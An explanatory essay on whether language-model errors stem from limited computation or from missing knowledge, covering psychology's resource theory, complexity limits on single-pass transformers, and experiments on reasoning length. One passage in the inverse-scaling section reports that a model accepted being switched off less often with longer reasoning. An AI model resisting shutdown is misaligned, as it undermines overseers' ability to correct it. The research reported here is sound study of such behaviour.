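# Distinguishing resource-limited incoherence from genuine reasoning error in language models

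## What does it mean for an error to come from a lack of resources?

Language models make mistakes, and they are sometimes incoherent, meaning they give two answers that cannot both be right. Some of these mistakes disappear when the model can use more computation to answer, and others remain however much it gets. Telling them apart helps in deciding whether to give the model more computation or to try better information, a clearer question or a different model.

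One example is a common-sense test item about somebody who tries to make little lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but has to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. The choices are "jars" and "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe how an experimental model called Huginn-0125 handled it. Huginn can run its internal state through the same part of its network repeatedly before it answers. Given the same sentence, the same model rated "jars" likelier after a few rounds and "glow sticks" likelier after more.

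The network may have answered "jars" because it had too little computation to work out the answer. It takes a step or two to see that whatever forces a person to buy larger jars must be the thing that goes inside them. Or the network may have learned a faulty rule, such as relying on how close "jars" is to "too big" in the sentence, in which case more computation would not have changed the answer. The later answer favours the first explanation, but one item with two options is weak evidence, since a model that merely wavered would be right half the time. Millière and Rathkopf also rely on a broader result from Geiping and colleagues (2025), who built the model and found that its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of rounds.

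### What "more compute" can mean

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. To choose each new token it runs its network once over the text so far. This single pass has a fixed length. In an ordinary model the token that completes "two plus two is" gets about as much computation as the first digit of the product of two ten-digit numbers. (Huginn is unusual in that its operator can lengthen the pass.)

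Reasoning tokens, also called chain of thought, are text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Each token brings another pass through the model, and later passes read what earlier ones wrote, so the model gets both more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Each pass produces a list of probabilities for the next token, and the software usually draws from that list at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. An experimenter can therefore sample twenty answers and keep the most common one. This takes twenty times as much computation, but unlike the passes within a single answer, the separate attempts can't build on each other.

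Model size is another resource. A model with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does more computation in each pass and stores more information. When a large model beats a small one, the reason may be the extra computation or a fact that the small model lacks, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Language models can use the same amount of computation in very different ways. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 20 trillion operations, excluding those needed to read the question. With the same number of operations, it could instead write a hundred separate answers of ten tokens each, or a model with a trillion parameters could write a single ten-token answer. These three approaches are unlikely to fail on the same questions. Long multiplication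 needs the thousand tokens in sequence because each line of working depends on the one before. Recalling the name of an obscure village needs the trillion parameters, though even the larger model may not have stored it.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, as opposed to during training. Interest in it is fairly recent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that long emphasized training and now gives a growing role to learning when someone queries the model.

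### Resource limits and data limits

Psychologists studying attention in the 1970s faced a version of this problem when they asked whether a person who did badly at a task would have done better with more effort. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow introduced the standard terms for this question in *On Data-Limited and Resource-Limited Processes* (1975). They counted processing effort, the various forms of memory capacity and communication channels as resources. A task is resource-limited if performance depends mainly on how much of these the person puts in, and data-limited if it depends mainly on the information available, so that further processing does little. A hearing test is almost purely data-limited, because the result depends on whether the tone is loud enough for the ear to detect, and a good working memory doesn't help.

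Norman and Bobrow drew performance as a function of resources, a curve they called the performance-resource function. In the version in Smith's (2003) course handout, *Resource Allocation Theory*, nothing happens below a minimum amount of resources, R_MIN. At R_MIN performance jumps to a base level, then climbs as resources grow. It may plateau until resources reach another threshold, then climb again. At R_DL it levels off for good, because the processing has extracted everything it can from the data. On this account, most processes have both resource-limited and data-limited stretches. "Resource-limited" therefore describes a stretch of the curve, and the same task can be resource-limited for someone in a hurry and data-limited for someone who takes more time.

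Norman and Bobrow also distinguished limits in the signal from limits in memory, and the distinction applies well to language models. The signal is the text of the question, which may be garbled or leave out something necessary. Memory is whatever training stored in the parameters.

Experiments on hearing show people moving from being limited by mental resources to being limited by the data they receive. In *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 240 people listen to two talkers at once and write down what one of them said. In some conditions the voices came to separate ears or occupied separate frequency bands, and in the hardest condition they overlapped in both respects. The participants also took six tests of memory and attention. Scores on these tests were most weakly linked to listening performance in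 the hardest condition, where too little of the target voice got through for mental capacity to make up for the loss. Knight and colleagues also cite an experiment by O'Leary and colleagues that illustrates how to test for a resource limit, by adding time and seeing whether errors shrink. It inserted silent pauses into rapid speech to give listeners time to catch up, which improved recall when the speech was moderately degraded but not when it was severely degraded.

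A flat curve is harder to read than it looks, however. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, borrowed the mathematics of production from economics and began with performance as a function of two things,

$$P = f(S, R),$$

where R is the amount of resources and S stands for everything that the situation fixes in advance, such as the quality of the input, the complexity of the response and the person's level of practice. In these terms a task is resource-limited where the slope of P with respect to R is above zero, and data-limited where the slope is zero. But Navon and Gopher doubted that R was one quantity. A mind has many mechanisms, each with a capacity of its own, so they rewrote the function as

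$$P = f(S, R_1, R_2, R_3).$$

Now there are several slopes, and an experiment that varies R₁ measures only one of them. Navon and Gopher give the example of a farm where eggplant picking goes best with five labourers to a tractor. If the farm starts with one tractor and five labourers and adds one more of each, the harvest does not double, because six people now share two tractors. In the extreme case, the proportions are rigid and a second tractor alone adds nothing, so an observer who varied only the tractors would conclude that the harvest had reached its ceiling. Navon and Gopher argue that flat stretches in data from people doing two tasks at once can mislead in the same way, because a task may have stopped responding to the resource that the other task freed but still benefit from a different one. They add that spare capacity may also lie idle because the system has never learned to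 redirect it, which practice can correct.

Some later psychologists objected to the term "resources". *Dual-Task Performance* recounts how the idea of one common pool gave way to more specific resources, because the effect of multitasking on performance often depends on which processes are involved. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* goes further and treats "resources" as an all-purpose metaphor that explains little and that different researchers measure in conflicting ways. The objection is weaker for language models, since anyone can count their tokens, samples and parameters, but it still applies because a thousand tokens that restate the question count the same as a thousand tokens of algebra.

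### A worked example

The figures in this table are fictitious. An experimenter gives one model three sets of questions and fixes the number of reasoning tokens it writes before each answer. Without a fixed number, the model would tend to write more on harder questions, and long reasoning would look harmful merely because the questions were harder.

| Reasoning tokens | Multiplying two large numbers | Years between the openings of two minor railway stations | Easy puzzle with a distracting detail |
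|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% correct | 35% correct | 92% correct |
| 1,000 | 71% | 58% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 61% | 79% |
| 16,000 | 99% | 61% | 66% |

The multiplication error almost disappears with more reasoning tokens. The first thousand tokens reduce the error rate by 59 percentage points, the next three thousand by about 8 points per thousand, and the last twelve thousand by a quarter of a point per thousand. The error is therefore resource-limited with respect to reasoning tokens, and most of the gain comes from the first 4,000. The reason the tokens helped is less clear. The model may have used them to keep track of carried digits, or the instruction to reason may have switched it from guessing to a procedure that it could have run in far fewer tokens. The figures also don't show how much reasoning the model would do if nobody set the amount.

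On the railway station questions, the error shrinks with longer reasoning and then levels off at 39 percent. The early gain presumably comes from recalling two dates separately and subtracting. The remaining error seems data-limited, because the model doesn't know the dates for some stations and no amount of reasoning will supply them. Putting the dates into the question would test this. If accuracy then rises to nearly 100 percent, missing information was the cause. Without that test, the plateau could have other explanations. The error might fall again once the reasoning is long enough to reach another threshold, or a larger model might do better even though a longer answer does not. The model may also have filled the last 12,000 tokens with repetition, or the answer key may have some dates wrong. The average accuracy of 61 percent is ambiguous too. The model might get the same 61 percent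 of questions right every time, in which case the errors are bias, or it might get each question right 61 percent of the time, in which case they are variance. Repeated sampling helps only with variance.

On the puzzle, error rises from 8 percent to 34 percent as the reasoning budget grows, whereas performance on the idealised curve of 1975 never falls as resources increase. The most likely reason is that reasoning tokens are also input, since the model reads what it has already written. In Navon and Gopher's notation, an increase in R also alters S. If the reasoning dwells on the distracting detail, later passes work from worse data than the first. A more mundane explanation is that the fixed budget forced the model to continue after it had finished, and it abandoned a correct answer. An experimenter could investigate this by stopping the same piece of reasoning at several points, asking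 for an answer at each, and noting where the correct one disappears. Whatever the cause, it would be odd to conclude from the bottom row that the model cannot do the puzzle, because it scored 92 percent in the top row.

### Competence, performance and other explanations

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour of a system exercising that capacity. Either can occur without the other, as when a student who lacks competence does well by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and fails.

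Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, which some readers will object to attributing to a language model. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They also note that researchers readily say that a model's success does not prove competence, but much more rarely say that its failure does not disprove it.

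This definition depends heavily, perhaps too heavily, on the phrase "ideal conditions." If the conditions are generous enough, hardly any failure would count against any system. A claim of competence is meaningful only if it specifies a resource budget, such as "this model can multiply ten-digit numbers, given 4,000 tokens." Whether failure on a smaller budget is excusable is a separate question, and partly a moral one.

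A lack of resources is only one possible explanation for a reasoning error. Psychologists spent decades arguing over experiments in which people reasoned badly about probability and logic. One prominent interpretation, which *Reason and Rationality* associates with research on heuristics and biases, is that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb instead. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) gives four alternatives to irrationality: the subject made a performance error, the subject had a computational limitation, the experimenter applied the wrong norm, or the subject interpreted the task differently.

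Each has a fair counterpart in a language model. A performance error is a slip, and the nearest equivalent is an unlucky draw, where the network gives the right word a probability of 90 percent but the software picks another. Huginn's "jars" would be a computational limitation. The wrong norm covers the faulty answer key in the railway example, and also subtler cases where the experimenter's standard of correctness doesn't suit the question. A different reading occurs when, for example, a model takes an altered version of a famous riddle for a misprint and answers the famous one. More reasoning might well correct that misreading, which complicates the tests, because an error that shrinks with more tokens may not have come from a shortage of computing power in any narrow sense.

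Stanovich and West tried to separate the four explanations by looking at differences between people. If wrong answers are random slips, people who give them on one task should be no more likely to give them on the next. If the task demands too much computation, people with less cognitive capacity should fail more often. They found computational limitations behind the apparently irrational answers on several tasks, and Stanovich applied the same method to all four explanations in a book. Language models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run the same model again with double the tokens but can't retest a person with double the working memory.

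### Three things that can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf name three factors that can make a competent model fail. The most familiar is an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed it a pair of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better English. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results. Judging grammar is a separate skill, and a model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to judge whether a sentence follows it.

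It is especially easy to mistake a lack of resources for a lack of ability when comparing models with people. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) reported that humans beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across deeply nested clauses. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

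It is not always obvious which demands of a task are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave models letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The models matched or surpassed the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models of that period did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Webb and colleagues. They concede that people have to count too, but think it is easier for someone who can look back at the shuffled alphabet on the page. A sceptic could answer that a general capacity for analogy is precisely the ability to apply a relation to an unfamiliar order. To settle such disputes, Millière and Rathkopf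 propose asking where the failure arises. They count a demand as auxiliary if the parts of the system that break down are not the parts that explain its successes. This rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it using test scores alone.

The factor most closely related to resources is what Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck. A model with this bottleneck is like a student who cannot do a sum mentally but gets it right with pen and paper. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that allowing a model more reasoning tokens raised its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions, so failure with few tokens was poor evidence of inability. Huginn also improves with extra rounds of computation, but these take place inside the network and produce no text, so the improvement cannot come from skill at putting the working into words.

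The remaining factor is mechanistic interference, in which a network contains a sound method but something else in the network disrupts it. Of all the factors, this one most complicates tests that raise a model's budget. The evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that a network could already have formed a general method for such sums while answers memorised earlier in training still spoiled its results on new ones. Those results became correct only when further training removed the memorised answers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found fully trained networks that ran several algorithms for the same sum in parallel, and a cruder algorithm could interfere with a better one.

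More reasoning tokens may not help with an error of this sort, because each additional pass may set off the same competition. A graph of accuracy against tokens could be flat, as in the railway station case, and suggest a lack of data even though the model had the right method all along. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the most direct way to find such factors is to examine the network's internal workings. They warn that researchers can sometimes identify a tidy mechanism that contributes very little to what the network does.

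## What can a language model not work out without writing anything down?

A language model that has to answer immediately has a single pass through its network, and a harder question doesn't add steps to that pass. Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a list of numbers for every token in the text, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. A layer can process all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run in order, so a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a higher layer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 40 layers has 40 rounds of computation whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

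A model can overcome this limit by writing, because each token it writes is fed back in as input. A result that took all 40 layers to produce is then available to the first layer on the next pass.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose a coin, a key, a ring, a button and a die lie in boxes 1 to 5, in that order. Somebody swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then of boxes 2 and 3, then of boxes 1 and 5. The boxes now hold the die, the ring, the coin, the button and the key. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the ring would be in box 5 instead of box 2, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to work out where the objects end up.

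The task is tedious but easy with pen and paper. The solver writes out the new arrangement after each swap, using only the previous line and the next swap. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but the last line is no harder to write than the first.

A network that can't write anything down could merge neighbouring swaps instead. One layer combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, at the same time, does the same for swaps 3 and 4, swaps 5 and 6, and so on. The next layer combines those results in pairs. Eight swaps need three rounds of merging, 64 need six, and 1,024 need ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough sequence of swaps needs more rounds than the network has layers.

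Some tasks that look similar don't have this problem. If somebody turns a 60-position dial a thousand times, the final position depends only on the sum of the turns, so a network can add them in any order, many at once.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the swapping task. Each step was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network had to output the overall result. Networks that answered without writing were given the correct running result at every position during training, not just the last. They could track the result for about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Merging steps in pairs, one round per layer, would have let eight layers handle 256 steps, so training probably did not find the best use of the depth. Networks that wrote the running result after each step were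 right every time at every length tested, up to 128 steps. When the experimenters replaced that writing with meaningless filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a transformer gains from a given amount of writing. They start from their earlier proof that a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each gate may read any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the network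 stores numbers with limited precision, as real networks do. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

Majority gates make counting easy for TC⁰ circuits, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't explain why models miscount letters. Even long multiplication can be done by a circuit of fixed depth, though ordinary training may never produce one.

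For a transformer that writes t(n) tokens before it answers a question of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left-hand side means that a transformer can do with t(n) written tokens whatever a simple computer can do in t(n) steps. The right-hand side means that a transformer can't do more than a computer whose memory is about as large as the amount it writes.

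| Written tokens for a question of n tokens | What transformers can solve | Is it a gain over a single pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | – |
| In proportion to log n (about ten for a thousand) | At most problems that need very little memory | Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| In proportion to n | Every task of tracking a fixed set of possible states, including the five boxes | Yes, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
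| In proportion to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a number of steps bounded by a power of n | Yes, if TC⁰ ≠ P |

The last row includes working out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a number of tokens proportional to the square of the input length to do this. If P equals NP, and only then, the row also includes finding 300 people on a social network who are all friends with each other. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity.

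These gains are theoretical. The proofs describe a transformer with suitable parameters, a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which one token draws on others) and a small change to the standard design, but they don't show that training would produce those parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

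### The unproved part

A single pass is provably limited to TC⁰, but the claim that the five-box task lies beyond TC⁰ depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of the input length, which is the depth that merging in pairs requires. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most theorists expect that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. David Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would make the two classes equal. A fixed-depth method does exist for tracking four objects.

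The conjecture still appears to be open. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), both from November, treat it as an assumption. On November 24 Fortnow reported that Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials by adding and multiplying. But in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow adds that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹. A proof of the conjecture would make the results about language models firmer. If somebody instead proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, those results would fail, and so would He and colleagues' guessing-level limit for the 60 rearrangements, since a shallow circuit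 could then solve the task outright.

### Filler, repetition and unwritten reasoning

In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman reported that meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, could reproduce some of the gains from written reasoning. The content of the reasoning still matters, because the dots are fixed in advance and can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first. They give the network more positions to compute at, but no more sequential steps. Repeating the question may help a model read it better, but it doesn't add a sequential step either. Both methods can help with work that divides into independent parts, but neither can replace written reasoning on the swapping task.

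To test how much models depend on the content of their written reasoning, He et al. had four openly available reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, work through competition mathematics problems, then altered the reasoning before the models answered. Replacing it with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, and by 82 points for the largest model on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the models could still copy the answer from the sentence that contained it. Shuffling individual tokens did as much damage as deleting all the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when cut off, so these figures could understate what they can do in one pass.

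Models differ in what they can do in one pass, even if the same bound applies to all of them. Without their reasoning, the models still answered between 13 and 33 percent of MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest did best. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds more generally that unwritten reasoning improves with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of this correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A better-trained network can make fuller use of its layers without contradicting the TC⁰ result, which concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit.

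Some design changes do alter the number of steps. Huginn, with its repeated rounds, is a looped transformer, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looping as a way to add sequential steps without putting them into words. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer. If the number of loops is fixed, the network is just deeper and the same kind of bound applies, but if the number of loops grows with the input, the bound no longer holds.

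Unlike transformers, recurrent networks carry a running state from each token to the next. The November paper on state tracking reports on several small networks trained on lists of 8 to 256 variable updates that included swaps. The transformers didn't fully master even those lengths. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet did, and its more flexible variant stayed accurate on lists about ten times longer. So the claim that language models can't do this without writing applies only to transformers of fixed depth.

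### Katzir's argument

The linguist Roni Katzir argues that extra time and memory do not help a language model, and that this makes such models poor theories of how people handle language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, 2026) restates the argument with the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". The sentence is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died, but hardly anyone can follow it. The difficulty grows with each nested clause and varies with details such as whether the innermost noun is replaced by a pronoun. A shortage of working memory explains this gradual difficulty, whereas a rule of grammar would simply forbid the sentence. People therefore have the competence to nest clauses, but memory limits their performance. Ziv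 and colleagues see "no reason to think that more (or less) time and working memory" would change how language models handle nested clauses or subject-verb agreement.

The claim that extra time doesn't help is close to true by construction for a single pass of an ordinary transformer, because the pass ends after the last layer. It is false as a general claim about models that write before they answer. In He and colleagues' experiment, the written steps provided both time and memory, and raised performance from guessing to a perfect score.

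Ziv and colleagues' claim is narrower than that, and success at tracking rearrangements doesn't prove that written steps help with nested clauses. Theory gives some reason to expect that they do. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a polynomial number of written steps is enough to decide whether any given grammar of nested phrases generates a given sentence, a task that a single pass can't perform in general unless TC⁰ = P. A direct test would give models sentences with deeper and deeper nesting and vary the number of reasoning tokens. Ziv and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they score eight models on the probability of a word in a sentence, which gives the models no chance to write out steps.

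Katzir could reply that written reasoning is the wrong kind of resource. Someone who loses track of the mouse is listening or reading without taking notes, while a model that works through the sentence in writing is more like a linguist analyzing it on paper. This is a reasonable objection to using the model as a theory of human memory, but in making it Katzir would concede that the model could make use of more time.

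The original 2023 argument also relied on asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested that method on six other models, whose probabilities they could read directly. As in Hu and Frank's comparison, reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better, so a wrong reply is weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar. Hu and Levy suggest that the gap between a model's probabilities and its replies could serve as a competence–performance distinction for language models. This distinction would differ from Katzir's, since the gap has no obvious connection with time or memory.

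### When was an immediate error unavoidable?

If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, any fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately must get some long lists of swaps wrong, however it was trained. But when a model fails at such a task without writing, the architecture may not be the cause, as several of the failures above and some others show.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on a different puzzle with 60 possible states, which a fixed-depth method can in principle solve without error. Without writing, the networks scored 25 percent at 128 steps, so they hadn't learned such a method in training. In another experiment, on the five-object task, the networks could write, but only after every second step or less often, and they did no better than guessing. Depth alone probably doesn't explain this, because four layers had been enough to combine about 30 steps when the training was more helpful.

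Large models fail after even fewer steps. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the 60-state puzzle, in which an object turns from one orientation to another, along with a table of what each rotation does. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3 percent, even with only four rotations. They did equally badly on a version that amounts to turning a dial and requires only addition. These models have many more layers than the small network that managed 30 steps, so a lack of layers can't explain their failure on four rotations. They may have had trouble using the table, or may never have learned to combine rotations internally. With written reasoning, the largest model reached 62 percent on four rotations and 29 percent on eight.

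The same caution applies to the strongest models. The November paper on state tracking tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 on long lists of changes to variables. They did well when each change set a variable to a stated value. When the changes swapped variables or added to a variable's current value, accuracy fell to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Adding to a running value is within TC⁰, and these are reasoning models, so the bound on a single pass doesn't explain the failure.

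A problem can lie outside TC⁰ because of a few hard inputs, even if a shallow circuit gets nearly all the others right. He and colleagues therefore measure a task by its ceiling, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on the inputs that actually occur. Given the conjecture, the ceiling for long random sequences of the 60 rearrangements is no better than guessing, so a wrong immediate answer needs no further explanation. Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME. If a model gets one of those problems wrong without reasoning and right with it, the error is resource-limited, but a better-trained network of the same depth might have solved the problem in one pass.

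## Do errors shrink when a model reasons for longer?

Errors often shrink when a model reasons for longer, and online shopping provides a clear recent example. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built imitation marketplaces where an AI agent has to search, compare and buy. Each request sets conditions, such as a laptop under $1,000, and asks for the best product on some attribute, such as price, so exactly one product is right. One version of each marketplace just lists its products. The other has the same catalogue and the same right answer, but uses eight common sales techniques to steer buyers towards other products, including sponsored listings and prices that leave out necessary extras until late in the purchase.

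Without the sales techniques, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the right product in all 20 general-retail tasks. With them, its success rate was 51.7 percent on the low setting and 90.0 percent on the high one, so most of the error was resource-limited. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 11.7 percent on low to 50.0 percent on medium, then levelled off at 48.3 percent on high. An agent that reasons more may also open more product pages, so some of these gains could come from better information rather than more thought about the same information.

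More reasoning did not help on a harder set of tasks, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. On its high setting, GPT-5.6-Sol chose correctly in 90 percent of attempts without the sales techniques but in none of 50 attempts with them. In all 50, it stopped on the first page of results. When Li and colleagues added a procedure that made the agent establish exactly what the user wanted before browsing and check its decision before buying, success rose to 80 percent. The model had been able to do the task but stopped searching too early, which resembles the idle capacity Navon and Gopher described.

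### Cutting reasoning short

An experimenter can also reduce or remove a model's reasoning and see whether errors grow. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* with two Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one condition, they inserted a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model went straight to its answer. In another, they asked the model to stay within a token budget.

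The ICBench benchmark measures inconsistency by checking whether a model changes its answer when the setting changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice, or when the prompt contains a misleading hint. It also checks whether the model's explanation contradicts its reasoning or omits a hint that influenced the answer. All of these inconsistencies became more common in both conditions, and susceptibility to hints nearly doubled when the models skipped their reasoning.

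Some of the answers would have changed on a second try anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore asked each question several times and subtracted the ordinary disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average of } \max(0,\; p - p_0)}{1 - \text{average of } p_0}$$

Here p₀ is how often two answers to the unaltered question disagree, and p is how often an answer to the altered version disagrees with an answer to the unaltered one. If p₀ is 0.20 and p is 0.36 on every question, the score is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2. The correction is incomplete because p₀ is measured only on the unaltered question. A hint that made the answers vary more, without favoring any particular answer, would still raise the score.

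These results suggest that some incoherence is resource-limited. However, cutting off models trained to reason at length may exaggerate the effect, as it may have in He and colleagues' tests.

### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

Models do worse on some tasks the longer they reason, a pattern known as inverse scaling in test-time compute. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this pattern in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and tested them on nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025.

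The tasks come in four categories. In the counting tasks, the model has to say how many things there are. The answer is two, but the question also contains irrelevant mathematics or code. In the regression tasks, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The deduction tasks are logic puzzles in which the model uses dozens of clues to work out who lives where, plays which sport and so on. The fourth category is questions about AI risk, such as whether the model minds being switched off.

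One of the counting questions begins "You have a board game and a video game" and ends with how many games there are. In between are a 13 percent probability that the games are imported, a 61 percent probability that they came from certain friends, and a friend's opinion that there are very unlikely to be more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 with extended reasoning turned off. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26 on the grounds that 13 times 2 is even and below 38.

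Gema and colleagues studied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the first, they imposed a budget by naming a number of tokens in the prompt, adding a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and telling the model to use all of its tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In the second, they mentioned no budget and let the length vary naturally. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

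They describe five ways longer reasoning went wrong. Irrelevant details increasingly distracted the Claude models. Under imposed reasoning budgets, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent on counting questions with mathematical distractors, and to about 80 percent on those with code. OpenAI's models resisted such details better but tended to overreact to familiar wording. For example, one question mentions a 50.7 percent chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the famous birthday problem and tried to solve it instead. OpenAI's o3 did better on such questions when extra distractors made the famous problem harder to recognise.

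On the grades task, several models drifted from sensible assumptions to misleading ones. Study time is the best predictor of the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73, but Opus 4 gave more and more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew. For one student with a real grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In the long reasoning, it focused on the student's nine hours of daily exercise. On the logic puzzles, models tended to test one hypothesis after another and doubt sound deductions in their longest answers, although even the largest puzzle needs only about 6,400 tokens to solve without false starts.

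The fifth problem is that a change in a model's attitude is hard to call an error, because attitudes have no agreed correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 percent of its answers at first, but in 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. On the same questions, o3's acceptance rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent. Most of the other AI-risk questions showed no clear trend in any model.

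The harm is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems, even in a set that contains irrelevant details, and distractors about philosophy or cognitive bias lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about 2 percentage points. On problems where larger models were known to do worse than smaller ones, accuracy mostly held steady or improved with longer reasoning.

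### Abandoning a correct answer

"Overthinking" can mean that a model ruins a good answer or that it wastes tokens after finding one. Such waste is common. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, interrupted Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning every 2,048 tokens and made it answer immediately. On a set of hard problems, 54 percent of the reasoning tokens came after the answer had stopped changing, and on a broader set 64 percent did.

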